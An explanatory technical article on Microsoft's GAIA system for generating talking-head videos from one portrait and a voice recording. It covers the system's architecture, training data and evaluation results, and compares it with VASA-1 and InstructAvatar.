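# Microsoft GAIA: talking avatars generated from one portrait and a voice recording

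## How GAIA turns a portrait and a voice recording into video

GAIA, short for Generative AI for Avatar, is a Microsoft research system that makes talking avatars, which are synthetic videos of a person's face speaking, driven by a recording or another video. The user supplies one portrait and one voice recording. GAIA is zero-shot, meaning it can animate people who are not in its training data without further training. He, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *GAIA*, a preprint dated 26 November. A slightly revised version (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

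In their survey of the field, *From Pixels to Portraits*, Gowda, Pandey and Gowda (2023) write the general task as V = f(I, c), where I is an image that fixes the person's identity, c is the signal that drives the movement, and V is the finished video. For GAIA, I is the portrait and c is the recording, cut into as many segments as the video has frames. These two inputs leave much of the video undetermined. The recording tightly constrains the lips, but people can say the same sentence with the head still, tilted or nodding, and the portrait shows the face in only one position.

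### Earlier systems: warping and 3D face models

Some earlier systems trained a separate model for each avatar, so every new face required more training. Systems that worked from one portrait reduced what a network had to learn by first converting the sound into a compact, hand-designed description of the face, then generating the picture from that description.

*MakeItTalk* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2020) used landmarks, the positions of key facial points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The system separates what the speaker says from who is speaking, then predicts how far each of 68 three-dimensional landmarks moves in every frame. This gives the network far fewer quantities to learn than the millions of pixels in raw video. For cartoons, the system then warps the portrait, which means animating it by shifting its parts. It divides the face into triangles between the landmarks,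 and each triangle carries its patch of the picture along as its corners move, which preserves the drawing's sharp edges. Although He and colleagues describe *MakeItTalk* as a warping method in general, for photographs a network generates each frame from scratch, using the portrait and a line drawing of the displaced landmarks.

Zhang, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *SadTalker*, preferred a 3D morphable model (3DMM), a parametric model of face shape and expression. It builds a face as

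S = S̄ + αU_id + βU_exp

where S̄ is the average face, and U_id and U_exp are fixed sets of variations in identity and in expression. The coefficients α (80 numbers) and β (64 numbers) set how much of each variation to mix in, and a rotation and a translation add the pose of the head. Zhang and colleagues chose the 3DMM because it keeps expression and head pose in separate numbers. With landmarks, a turn of the head moves every point on the face, and they blamed this entanglement for the distorted faces of earlier systems. They also noted that speech has a close connection to the lips and a loose one to the head, so SadTalker predicts expression with one network and generates pose with another. It warps too: the coefficients move a set of 3D keypoints, and the renderer deforms the portrait to match.

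He and colleagues argue that such aids make the task easier but hinder learning directly from the data, and that the results can look unnatural and vary too little. With a 3DMM that has 64 expression coefficients, for example, a network can produce only mixtures of the built-in variations, however much video it learns from. Zhang and colleagues conceded part of this, listing stiff expressions and incoherent video among the problems of methods that use explicit 3D information. Warping moves the portrait's existing pixels, so it has little to work with if the person's eyes are closed. He and colleagues report that most of the rival systems they ran kept the eyes shut in that case.

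The aids reduce the amount of training data needed. MakeItTalk's lip-movement module was trained on six hours of video of one speaker, and SadTalker's speech-to-motion networks were trained on 1,890 clips of 46 people. GAIA, which uses neither aid, was trained on more than a thousand hours of video.

### Stage one: separating appearance from motion

GAIA replaces the hand-designed descriptions with learned ones. Speech changes the movement of a face, while the person's looks and the background typically stay the same throughout a video. GAIA therefore uses one network to encode appearance and motion separately, so that either can change alone (researchers call this disentanglement). A second network generates the motion from speech.

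The first network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress data into latents, compact sets of numbers, and to rebuild the data from them. GAIA's VAE has two encoders, Eₐ for appearance and Eₘ for motion, and one decoder, D. Each training example uses two frames, i and j, from the same clip. The appearance encoder receives frame i as a full-color image, xₐ(i). The motion encoder receives only the landmarks of frame j, xₘ(j), which come from an external tool. They enter as an array with the same height and width as the photograph, in effect a drawing of the key points. The three steps are

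zₐ(i) = Eₐ(xₐ(i))

zₘ(j) = Eₘ(xₘ(j))

x̂ₐ(j) = D(zₐ(i), zₘ(j))

where zₐ and zₘ are the two latents and x̂ₐ(j) is the attempted reconstruction of frame j. Because the motion latent is smaller, GAIA enlarges it to the size of the appearance latent before joining the two.

Suppose frame i shows a woman with her mouth closed, and frame j shows her halfway through an "ah". To reproduce frame j, the decoder needs both her skin, her hair and the room behind her from frame i, and the shape of her open mouth from the landmarks of frame j, which contain no colors. If both encoders worked from frame j, the appearance latent would already include the open mouth, and the decoder could ignore the motion latent. Taking the appearance from another moment prevents this. It also means the motion latent doesn't need to carry appearance, since the landmarks contain almost none and the decoder can get it all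 from frame i.

The training loss has three terms:

L_VAE = L_rec + L_kl + L_dis

The reconstruction loss L_rec penalizes perceptible differences between the rebuilt frame and the real one. The term L_kl, a Kullback–Leibler penalty, pulls the latents toward a standard normal distribution, which keeps them in an orderly range. The third term comes from a discriminator f, an extra network that learns to tell real frames from rebuilt ones:

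L_dis = log f(x) + log(1 − f(x̂))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity, and the encoders and decoder to lower the total. Training against the discriminator pushes the VAE toward frames with realistic detail, whereas a reconstruction loss alone tends to produce blurry ones.

This split leaves part of a person's identity in the motion latent, because landmarks record the shape of the face, such as the jawline and the distance between the eyes, as well as its movement. *Ditto* (2024), a later system, instead uses a diffusion model to generate motion that is independent of identity, on the grounds that different people's faces move in highly consistent ways. It adds identity back only when it renders pixels. *Ditto* also criticizes the latents of standard pretrained VAEs for mixing motion with texture. GAIA's separate encoders largely avoid this problem, but its motion latent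 still contains face shape, which the second stage uses.

### Stage two: generating motion by removing noise

The trained VAE converts every training clip into a sequence of motion latents. The second network learns to produce such sequences from speech. It is a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step.

Diffusion suits this task because one recording can fit many movements. If half the speakers in the data turn left at some word and half turn right, a network trained with squared error to map speech directly to a single movement will minimize its error by keeping the head in the middle. *Model See Model Do* (2025), a later paper on speech-driven facial animation, lists avoiding this "regression to the mean" as a key advantage of diffusion models.

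The mathematics begins with a process that destroys data. Let z₀ be a clean sequence of motion latents and let time t run from 0 to 1. The forward process is

dzₜ = −½ βₜ zₜ dt + √βₜ dwₜ

where the noise schedule βₜ sets the pace and wₜ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. At each instant the first term shrinks the latent slightly toward zero and the second adds a little noise. The 2023 preprint also gives the solution, which the conference version leaves out. Write B(t) for the accumulated noise schedule, the integral of β from 0 to t. Given z₀, the noisy latent zₜ then follows a normal distribution with

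mean = e^(−B(t)/2) z₀

variance = 1 − e^(−B(t))

As B(t) grows, the mean fades to zero and the variance approaches one. By t = 1 almost nothing but noise remains.

Generation runs the clock backward, from pure noise at t = 1 to a clean latent at t = 0:

dzₜ = −(½ zₜ + ∇ log pₜ(zₜ)) βₜ dt + √βₜ dw̃ₜ

Here w̃ₜ is Brownian motion in reversed time and pₜ is the probability density of noisy latents at time t. The gradient ∇ log pₜ(zₜ), called the score, points in the direction in which a noisy latent becomes more probable, so following it leads back toward realistic facial movement. GAIA can also generate with a version of the equation that has no random term, dzₜ = −½ (zₜ + ∇ log pₜ(zₜ)) βₜ dt.

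The score is the only unknown in these equations. He and colleagues write that their network, S, estimates it, yet their loss compares something else. S outputs ẑ₀, a prediction of the clean latent, and training reduces its squared distance from the true z₀. Shen, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *NaturalSpeech 2*, supply the missing step. Their system, a Microsoft speech synthesizer, shares three authors with GAIA and uses the same diffusion equations. In the notation above, their formula is

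score ≈ (e^(−B(t)/2) ẑ₀ − zₜ) / (1 − e^(−B(t)))

This follows from the normal distribution. The gradient of a normal log-density at a point is the mean minus that point, divided by the variance. If z₀ were known, substituting the mean and variance would give the score. But many clean latents could have led to the same zₜ, so the true score is the average of this expression over all of them, weighted by how probable each is. Because the expression is linear in z₀, calculating the score requires only the weighted average of z₀, which a network trained on squared error learns to predict.

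For an example with a single number, suppose that e^(−B(t)/2) is 0.5 at some moment, which makes the variance 0.75. The noisy value is 1.6, and the network predicts a clean value of 2. Given that clean value, the noisy value would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, so the score is (1 − 1.6) / 0.75 = −0.8, which pulls the noisy value down.

The diffusion model's loss also uses squared error, which causes the averaging problem, but the model avoids an averaged result by revising its prediction over many steps. Near t = 1, ẑ₀ is close to an average of all the movements that fit the recording. But each step moves the latent only slightly toward that prediction, and the random starting noise already tips the latent toward one movement or another. As the noise clears, fewer movements remain compatible with zₜ, and the predictions sharpen until the head has turned one way.

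### How speech, the portrait and head pose guide the result

The network takes several further inputs to tie the movement to a particular recording and person. Its backbone is a Conformer, an architecture from speech recognition that combines attention with convolution. How each input enters the Conformer's blocks depends on how that input relates to the video.

A pretrained network, wav2vec 2.0, converts the recording into features, and a small speech encoder adapts them. GAIA then adds these features element by element to the hidden features of each block, so the speech features for a given moment act on the frame for that moment. It also adds the noise level t at the input of each block.

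The portrait contributes a reference motion latent, zₘ(i), which comes from a single frame and so has no such alignment in time. It enters through cross-attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw on the relevant parts of the reference. Because the motion latent includes face shape, the reference supplies the facial contour and eye shape that the generated motion has to fit. During training the reference is a random frame from the clip, and in use it is the portrait. He and colleagues also tried sending speech through cross-attention, but lip synchronization became clearly worse.

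Head pose has its own channel. An open-source tool measures pitch, yaw and roll in each training frame, and a learned linear layer adds these three numbers to the output of the speech encoder. With the pose given, the diffusion model has less ambiguity to resolve and can concentrate on the mouth and the expression. In use, a person can specify the poses by hand or take them from another video. Otherwise a pose predictor, a small convolutional network, estimates them from the speech. The speech encoder, the pose predictor and the diffusion model train together on the loss

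L_dif = E[ ‖ẑ₀ − z₀‖² + L_mse(xₚ, x̂ₚ) ]

where E denotes the average over training examples and noise levels, and the second term is the mean squared error between the measured poses xₚ and the predicted poses x̂ₚ.

The pose predictor fits awkwardly with the case for diffusion. He and colleagues single out head pose as having several plausible values for one sentence, yet the predictor is trained with squared error, without denoising, and gives only one answer per recording. One would expect it to favor moderate, averaged head movement. SadTalker, by contrast, samples head pose from a learned distribution. Any averaging did not outweigh the benefit of the pose channel, since raters in He and colleagues' tests found the motion more varied with the channel than without it.

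### One clip in numbers

GAIA works at 256 × 256 pixels. The appearance encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, which gives a latent of 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072 numbers. The motion encoder shrinks each side by 16, which gives 16 × 16 × 3, or 768 numbers. GAIA uses a smaller latent for motion because landmarks usually contain less information than a photograph.

To make a 250-frame clip, the longest that the diffusion model trains on, GAIA first encodes the portrait image into an appearance latent and the portrait's landmarks into a reference motion latent. The diffusion model then starts from random noise, with a block of 768 numbers for each frame, and denoises the whole sequence into motion latents, guided by the speech. The decoder combines each motion latent with the appearance latent to produce a frame. The appearance latent stays the same throughout the clip, so the face and background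 have a stable source.

For a 250-frame video, the diffusion model generates 768 motion values per frame, or 192,000 in total. The finished video has 256 × 256 pixels per frame and three color values per pixel, for a total of 49,152,000 values, 256 times as many. GAIA still uses more values per frame to describe motion than systems with hand-designed descriptions, such as MakeItTalk, which predicts 204 landmark coordinates, and SadTalker, which uses 64 expression coefficients and six numbers for pose.

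### Dependence on outside tools

However, all 768 of those values derive from landmarks, so the motion latent cannot capture a movement that the landmark tool misses. He and colleagues list GAIA's reliance on pretrained landmark and head-pose extractors as a limitation, and write that it may hinder end-to-end learning, in which all parts of a system train together toward the final result. An error by either tool enters the training data, and GAIA's training cannot correct the tool.

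The limitation also qualifies the paper's claim that GAIA "eliminates the domain priors". The system does without warping and 3DMM coefficients, but it still relies on landmarks, which are points on the face that people chose as important. Encoding the landmarks as learned motion latents does improve the results, which were worse when He and colleagues had the diffusion model generate landmark coordinates directly.

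*GAIA* left disentanglement without landmarks to future work. *Make Your Actor Talk* (2024) still represented motion with landmarks, on the grounds that they are more effective and robust than 3DMM coefficients, while Microsoft's *VASA-1* (2024) learned its latent space for faces from unlabeled videos of people talking.

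## Training data and test results

To train GAIA, He and colleagues gathered 8,206 hours of video of 16,947 speakers, then discarded most of the footage.

### Where the videos came from

| Source | Hours, raw | Hours, filtered | Speakers, raw | Speakers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDTF | 16 | 14 | 362 | 359 |
| Casual Conversations v1 | 750 | 330 | 3,011 | 2,957 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 440 | 183 | 5,567 | 4,646 |
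| Internal collection | 7,000 | 642 | 8,007 | 8,007 |
| Total | 8,206 | 1,169 | 16,947 | 15,969 |

HDTF (High Definition Talking Face) and the two Casual Conversations sets are public. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the first version of Casual Conversations, describes about fifteen one-minute recordings of each participant. Participants supplied their own age and gender, and the dataset includes labels for their apparent skin tone, so that researchers can check whether AI systems work equally well for different groups. The participants were paid actors who had agreed to take part, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021).

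Much less is known about the internal Microsoft collection, which supplies half of the speakers and 55% of the hours in the filtered data. The GAIA researchers write that they collected it to make the model "scalable and unbiased". They do not state where the videos came from, whether the people in them agreed to this use, or the breakdown of speakers by age, gender or skin tone. They also give no test results by demographic group, so there is no evidence that the model is unbiased.

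Three automatic filters removed 86% of the footage. One keeps the lips in view by dropping frames in which the speaker turns too far from the camera. It checks an angle calculated from the eye corners and the tip of the nose, which should be close to 180 degrees when a person faces the camera. Another drops frames in which the face moves more than a set distance between neighboring frames. The third removes frames in which the speaker is silent or wearing a mask, because the sound and the visible lips don't correspond. GAIA's training set includes only unbroken runs of acceptable frames longer than three seconds. The VAE's training data went through looser filters because that network doesn't have to match sound to lips.

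The filters kept 88% of the HDTF footage but only 9% of the internal collection. All 8,007 internal speakers remained, with just under five minutes of video each on average. The GAIA paper reports that models trained on the raw videos produced worse video in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. The filtering probably also left GAIA with few side views or fast head movements to learn from.

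### The speech-driven test

He and colleagues tested the whole system on 500 videos from TalkingHead-1KH, a dataset that GAIA had not trained on. Each system animated the first frame of a video. Twenty "experienced users" then watched the results one at a time and rated them from 1 to 5 for naturalness, lip synchronization, lack of jitter, visual quality and diversity of motion.

The systems compared with GAIA included MakeItTalk, SadTalker and Audio2Head, which work from a portrait and speech. The comparison also included PC-AVS and PD-FGC, which need a driving video as well, to supply movement that the speech does not determine.

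He and colleagues added three automatic metrics. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A pretrained image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the metric compares the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower scores are better. FID treats a video as a set of separate frames, so shuffling them would not change the score.

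Sync-D measures lip synchronization with SyncNet, a network trained to place matching sound and mouth movements close together in a shared space. The score is the average distance between the two, and lower is normally better. The Motion Stability Index (MSI) measures how free a video is of jitter, and higher is better. *StableFace* (2022), by a team including two of GAIA's authors, introduced the MSI as the first objective metric of motion stability for talking faces.

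| System | Naturalness | Motion diversity | Visual quality | Lip sync | Lack of jitter | FID | Sync-D | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 2.148 | 2.571 | 2.789 | 2.161 | 1.739 | 28.894 | 9.932 | 1.140 |
| Audio2Head | 2.355 | 3.298 | 2.494 | 3.278 | 2.014 | 28.607 | 8.508 | 0.635 |
| PC-AVS | 2.797 | 2.091 | 3.452 | 3.843 | 3.546 | 59.464 | 8.341 | 0.677 |
| SadTalker | 2.884 | 2.625 | 3.569 | 4.012 | 4.020 | 22.322 | 8.606 | 1.165 |
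| PD-FGC | 3.283 | 4.512 | 3.417 | 3.893 | 1.905 | 58.943 | 8.573 | 0.478 |
| GAIA | 4.362 | 4.243 | 4.320 | 4.332 | 4.345 | 22.924 | 8.528 | 1.181 |

GAIA beat SadTalker by a wide margin in naturalness and motion diversity, but by much less in lip synchronization. That fits the argument for learning motion from data, since SadTalker already handled the lips fairly well but moved the rest of the face too little. PD-FGC came closer to GAIA than SadTalker did in naturalness and beat GAIA in motion diversity, but He and colleagues had let it copy pose, expression and eye movement from the real video of each test clip. Raters still found its output jittery.

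SadTalker had a slightly better FID than GAIA, and Audio2Head and PC-AVS had better Sync-D scores. Those Sync-D scores are limited evidence of better lip synchronization, because all three systems scored better than real videos (8.548), and GAIA came closest to that figure. Audio2Head also beat SadTalker on Sync-D, yet raters put its lip synchronization well below SadTalker's.

The human ratings are therefore the main evidence for GAIA, and they come from a test that its own developers ran. The developers don't explain what made the users "experienced", and they report neither confidence intervals nor ratings of real videos, which would show how much room for improvement remained above 4.362. The panel was small, though not unusually so. *VASA-3D* (2025), a paper on 3D talking heads, used 15 people. The size of the panel probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 1.5 points on a five-point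 scale. However, all of GAIA's videos were 256 × 256 pixels, and frames that small hide flaws in skin, hair and teeth.

An independent comparison would help, but GAIA is often missing from comparisons where one might expect it. *Beyond Monologue* (2026), whose metrics still include FID and SyncNet scores, compares its own system with six recent ones but not with GAIA.

### Separating the method from the data

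GAIA's VAE can also animate a portrait without the diffusion model, using landmarks from an existing video, called the driving video. The researchers tested this in two ways. In self-reconstruction, the portrait is the first frame of the driving video, and the VAE rebuilds the remaining frames from their landmarks. In cross-reenactment, the portrait comes from a different video, so one person's face follows another person's movements. They repeated the second test five times for each driving video, with a new random portrait and 100 generated frames each time.

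The VAE beat three systems that rely on warping (FOMM, HeadGAN and face-vid2vid) on every metric in both tests. Because it had learned from different data, He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training a small version of the VAE on VoxCeleb2, a public dataset that HeadGAN and face-vid2vid had used. The table compares both versions with face-vid2vid, the strongest of the three overall. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy (higher is better), and AKD is the average distance between corresponding landmarks in the generated and real videos (lower is better).

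| System | Self: FID | Self: PSNR | Self: AKD | Cross: FID | Cross: AKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| face-vid2vid | 18.604 | 23.681 | 2.195 | 28.093 | 3.630 |
| GAIA's VAE, 80M parameters, VoxCeleb2 | 16.099 | 22.896 | 1.434 | 27.643 | 2.968 |
| GAIA's VAE, 700M parameters, own data | 15.730 | 23.942 | 1.442 | 15.200 | 2.003 |

When trained on VoxCeleb2, the VAE still follows movement more accurately than face-vid2vid. This is evidence for the method itself, although the accuracy measure, AKD, may favor a system that receives landmarks as input. In cross-reenactment, however, GAIA's advantage in image quality, measured by FID, shrinks from 12.9 points to less than half a point, so most of that gain came from the data, the larger network or both. The experiment can't separate the two because the VoxCeleb2 version also used a smaller network.

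GAIA's filtered dataset gave the 80M network no advantage on self-reconstruction, the easier of the two tasks. When He and colleagues trained the network on about 1,000 hours of this data, its FID was 17.486, worse than the 16.099 it reached with VoxCeleb2.

He and colleagues report no such control for the speech-driven test, although SadTalker was trained on far less video than GAIA. How the two models would compare if trained on the same data is unknown.

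### What more parameters and more data added

Tianyu He and colleagues trained each part of GAIA in three sizes, using 16 Nvidia V100 processors. For the smallest VAE, doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 hours lowered the FID from 18.353 to 17.486. Enlarging the network from 80 million to 700 million parameters lowered it further, to 15.730. A version with 1.7 billion parameters scored slightly worse, at 15.886, so they kept the middle size.

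The diffusion model kept improving with more data and parameters. With 180 million parameters, its Sync-D fell from 9.145 to 8.913 when the training data grew from 100 hours to 1,000. Larger versions reached 8.603 with 600 million parameters and 8.528 with 1.2 billion. Even with far more training data, GAIA needed 600 million parameters to match SadTalker's score of 8.606. The largest version scores slightly lower than real video, so Sync-D is no longer a useful guide to whether a larger one would help.

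The paper's figures for total model size are not quite consistent. It describes models "from 150M to 2B" parameters, but the smallest VAE and smallest diffusion model together have 260 million. The upper figure roughly matches the system used in the main test, which has 1.9 billion, but the largest VAE and largest diffusion model together would have 2.9 billion.

### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation study, He and colleagues removed or replaced one component of GAIA at a time and ran the test again. They used a smaller version, made of the 700M VAE and the 180M diffusion model.

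| Version | Sync-D | MSI | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.913 | 1.132 | 24.242 |
| Without disentanglement | 12.680 | 1.423 | 140.009 |
| Without head pose | 9.134 | 1.208 | 23.648 |
| Without diffusion | 9.817 | 1.486 | 21.049 |
| Generating landmark coordinates | 9.331 | 1.038 | 27.022 |
| Transformer instead of Conformer | 9.312 | 0.623 | 25.385 |

Disentangling motion from appearance matters most. Without it, the diffusion model has to generate a latent for the entire frame, including the person's looks and the background, and the output is unusable. The MSI still rises, so a failed video can get a high stability score.

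In the version without diffusion, the Conformer predicts motion directly from speech. This version has the best FID and MSI in the table, but its lip synchronization is clearly worse. The averaging problem that diffusion avoids probably explains the good scores, since neither metric penalizes dull motion. A face that moves moderately and stays near the portrait's pose is steady, which raises the MSI, and its individual frames look realistic, which lowers the FID. He and colleagues cite this result when they suggest that varied head poses may have worsened GAIA's FID relative to SadTalker's.

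Replacing the Conformer with an ordinary Transformer, which has no convolutions, nearly halved the MSI. Convolutions combine information from neighboring frames, which would help keep the movement smooth.

He and colleagues also compared ways of feeding in the speech and the reference motion, and wrote that the one they chose was best on all three metrics. Their figures support this only for Sync-D. Sending both inputs through cross-attention gave a slightly higher MSI (1.139), and swapping the two routes gave a slightly lower FID (24.021). Both alternatives had worse Sync-D scores, above 10, so the choice was still sensible.

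### Controlling the avatar

Besides supplying a voice recording, users can control a GAIA avatar in three ways. The simplest is to set the head pose, while the lips and expression continue to follow the speech.

He and colleagues also describe a mode with more control, "fully controllable" generation, in which the mouth and jaw follow the speech and everything else on the face copies a reference video. For this they trained a separate diffusion model that generates landmark coordinates. During generation, the model fills in the landmarks around the mouth and keeps the others at their positions in the reference video. This may reduce quality somewhat, since generating landmark coordinates did worse on all three metrics in the ablation study. He and colleagues show examples of both modes but give no scores for either.

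The Microsoft researchers also tested controlling the avatar with text. In some Casual Conversations v1 recordings, an off-screen voice tells the participant what to do, and the participant does it. The researchers turned these recordings into 24,000 pairs of written instructions and video clips, totaling 28.8 hours. They then retrained the diffusion model with encoded text in place of speech. Given a portrait and an instruction such as "please smile", the model produces a short clip of the person following the instruction.

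For the test, the researchers chose ten portraits from outside the training set and wrote ten instructions for each. Five volunteers with relevant professional knowledge rated the resulting videos from 0 to 5. The average scores were 4.21 for following the instruction, 4.41 for video quality and 4.64 for preserving the person's identity. These scores suggest that the mode works, but with five raters, 100 videos and no rival system for comparison, they are weaker evidence of how well it works.

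Because text replaced speech in this version, a user could not ask the avatar to say a sentence sadly. *InstructAvatar* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added that ability. Six of its eight authors had worked on GAIA, and the system separates motion from appearance as GAIA does. Its diffusion model takes both speech and text. It processes text about an emotion that lasts the whole video separately from text about actions that unfold over time, such as a slow turn of the head. For actions without speech, the model receives a silent recording.

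The combination exposed a problem with GAIA's reference frame. During training, that frame comes from the clip the model has to reproduce, so it can reveal the speaker's emotion and make the text less necessary. Wang and colleagues instead took the frame from a video of the same person showing a different emotion.

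## How GAIA relates to VASA-1

In April 2024, about five months after the GAIA preprint, nine researchers at Microsoft Research Asia posted *VASA-1*. Their system also turns one portrait and a voice recording into a talking avatar, but it runs fast enough for live conversation. NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, accepted *VASA-1* for an oral presentation later that year. Both systems come from Microsoft and do the same job, but the papers connect them too loosely to show that GAIA was an early version of VASA-1.

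### How VASA-1 works

VASA-1 also has two stages. In the first, encoders split a face image into four parts: a 3D volume of features (V) that describes the person's appearance in a standard position, an identity code (z_id), the head pose (z_pose) and the "facial dynamics" (z_dyn). z_dyn covers everything the face does, including lip movement, expression, gaze and blinking. A decoder D warps the volume into the required pose and expression, then turns it into an image.

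The encoders and decoder learn from unlabeled videos by swapping parts between frames. Take frames i and j from the same video. The decoder produces two images:

Î₁ = D(Vⱼ, z_idⱼ, z_poseᵢ, z_dynⱼ)

Î₂ = D(Vᵢ, z_idᵢ, z_poseᵢ, z_dynⱼ)

Training compares frame j, given the head pose of frame i, with frame i, given the facial dynamics of frame j. Both images should show the same person with the same pose and expression, so the loss penalizes any difference between them. Without this loss, the model copied sideways glances and lopsided mouths poorly, as these often accompany a turn or tilt of the head.

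Another loss transfers one person's movement to a different person and uses a face-recognition network to check that the second person still looks like themselves. This loss raised the average similarity score from 0.72 to 0.80 in a test on 5,400 clips.

In the second stage, a diffusion model generates the head pose and facial dynamics together from speech. Its network is a transformer that, like GAIA's network, predicts the clean motion sequence and trains on squared error. The model processes long recordings in windows. Each window receives the last few frames of motion and sound from the previous one, which keeps the movement continuous.

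Users can also set three optional signals: the main gaze direction, the head's distance from the camera, and an emotion offset. The offset strengthens or moderately changes the emotion in the voice. The researchers did not design it to produce an emotion that contradicts the recording.

To make the motion follow these inputs more closely, VASA-1 uses classifier-free guidance. During training, the researchers randomly removed each input, so the network also learned to predict motion without it. During generation, the system compares the predictions with and without an input and exaggerates the difference. For speech alone, the formula is

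X̂ = H_with + λ(H_with − H_without)

where H_with and H_without are the two predictions and λ sets the strength. If the network predicts 6 for some number with the speech and 4 without it, then λ = 0.5, the default for speech, gives 7.

### Results and speed

The VASA-1 researchers trained the face model on VoxCeleb2, which has videos of about 6,000 people. For the diffusion model, they added their own high-resolution videos of about 3,500 more. The total was about 500,000 clips of 2 to 10 seconds each, or between about 280 and 1,390 hours, a range that includes GAIA's 1,169 hours.

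The VASA-1 team tested their model on two sets of videos. The table gives results for the harder set, 32 one-minute clips mostly from online coaching and lectures. CAPP, a metric the team introduced, measures how well head movement matches the speech (higher is better). "Head motion" is the average change in head angle between neighboring frames. Fréchet video distance (FVD) extends FID to 25-frame sequences, so unlike FID it depends on the order of the frames (lower is better).

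| System | Sync-D | CAPP | Head motion | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 14.340 | 0.002 | 0.190 | 304.83 |
| Audio2Head | 8.211 | 0.205 | 0.239 | 209.77 |
| SadTalker | 8.850 | 0.383 | 0.252 | 214.51 |
| VASA-1, 10% of the data | 6.645 | 0.441 | 0.229 | 147.40 |
| VASA-1 | 6.635 | 0.465 | 0.316 | 105.88 |
| Real video | 7.254 | 0.559 | 0.405 | 29.25 |

VASA-1 beat all three rivals on every metric, though its heads still moved less than real ones and its FVD was far from real video's. Its Sync-D was better than real video's because of the guidance on speech. Without that guidance, the score was 7.345, slightly worse than real video's.

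The version of VASA-1 trained on a tenth of the data is a useful control that GAIA's speech-driven test lacks. It shows that most of VASA-1's advantage in lip synchronization does not depend on a large dataset. *VASA-1* overstates the results by claiming that the smaller-data version also beats earlier methods in motion intensity. That version scores 0.229 for head motion, lower than both Audio2Head and SadTalker. More data mainly gave VASA-1 livelier head movement and better video.

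On a desktop computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, VASA-1 generates 512 × 512 video at up to 40 frames per second when streaming, after an initial delay of 170 milliseconds, and at 45 frames per second when not streaming. These figures are for the default 50 denoising steps. Using 10 steps instead improved lip synchronization and would make motion generation five times as fast, but it reduced head motion from 0.316 to 0.243, probably because fewer steps leave the movement closer to an average.

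### The two systems part by part

| | GAIA | VASA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the motion latent | Landmarks from an outside tool | Video frames |
| Appearance | 2D latent | 3D volume, which the decoder warps |
| Head pose | An input to the diffusion model, from a predictor or the user | An output of the diffusion model |
| Parameters | 1.9 billion | About 229 million |
| People in the training data | 15,969 | About 9,500 |
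| Resolution | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 |
| Generation | Whole clip at once | One window at a time, up to 40 frames per second |
| Evaluation | 20 human raters and three automatic metrics | Automatic metrics and visual examples |

The most important difference is the source of the motion latent. VASA-1's encoder takes the whole face as input and can encode whatever helps to reconstruct it, including movements that landmarks don't capture. This lets VASA-1 achieve disentanglement without landmarks, which GAIA's developers left to future work. VASA-1 still isn't fully end-to-end, because its two stages are trained separately and outside tools supply the speech features, the labels for gaze, distance and emotion, and the face-recognition features for the identity loss.

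VASA-1 also avoids GAIA's awkward treatment of head pose. It samples the pose along with the expression, so it can produce different head movements and expressions each time. GAIA takes the pose as an input, which gives the user more direct control. VASA-1 uses separate codes for pose and facial dynamics, so a user can still replace the generated poses before the decoder draws the frames.

VASA-1 returns to warping, an approach that GAIA rejected. But its decoder warps a 3D volume of learned features, and a network then generates the image from them, so it has more information to use than a method that shifts the portrait's pixels.

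*VASA-1* gives no running time for GAIA, but the two designs suit different uses. GAIA denoises a complete clip, which works well for a finished recording. VASA-1 works in windows, so it can start showing video while the speech continues. Its network is also about an eighth the size of GAIA's.

The published scores don't show which system makes better videos. Both teams tested SadTalker and used Sync-D, but the two systems' margins over SadTalker aren't comparable. GAIA beat it by 0.078 in a test where SadTalker already scored close to real video, which left little room for improvement, whereas VASA-1 beat it by more than 2 in a test where SadTalker was well behind real video. GAIA matched real video's score on its own test set, and VASA-1 without speech guidance nearly did so on the one-minute clips. The papers share no measure of naturalness, because the VASA-1 team reported no human ratings.

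### Whether GAIA was a precursor

GAIA came first, but the two papers list no authors in common. According to the contribution statement in *VASA-1*, Jiaolong Yang initiated the idea, led the project and designed the overall framework.

The VASA-1 paper cites GAIA once, in the introduction, among twelve works that illustrate how much attention talking faces have attracted. The researchers don't discuss GAIA's method, include it in their tests or report using its code, weights or data. They based their face model's representation and basic losses on face-vid2vid, one of the warping systems that GAIA's VAE had outperformed, and on MegaPortraits, a 2022 system for animating portraits.

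The similarities between the designs are only weak evidence that VASA-1 was derived from GAIA. Both systems encode speech with wav2vec 2.0 and recombine parts of different frames to separate appearance from motion. But *VASA-1* calls this kind of recombination common and credits an earlier method, DPE, with inspiring its swap of pose and expression. Both systems also use diffusion, which was already in wide use by then.

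In the VASA-1 paper's acknowledgments, the team thanks seven colleagues, including GAIA author Xu Tan, for discussions and suggestions. Ideas may therefore have passed between the two teams, but the acknowledgments don't describe Tan's suggestions.

GAIA is therefore a precursor to VASA-1 in the sense that it is an earlier Microsoft system for the same task, but the paper gives no evidence that VASA-1 was built on it.

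### InstructAvatar, the closer relative

InstructAvatar, the text-controlled system from 2024, continued GAIA's design and shares six authors with it. Both its preprint and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 list Peking University as the only affiliation, so its connection to GAIA's researchers is clearer than any connection to Microsoft.

Wang and colleagues kept GAIA's VAE, its rules for filtering videos, its head-pose predictor, its use of a reference frame and the Conformer backbone of its diffusion model. Their main addition was a way to feed text into a model that could already generate talking avatars.

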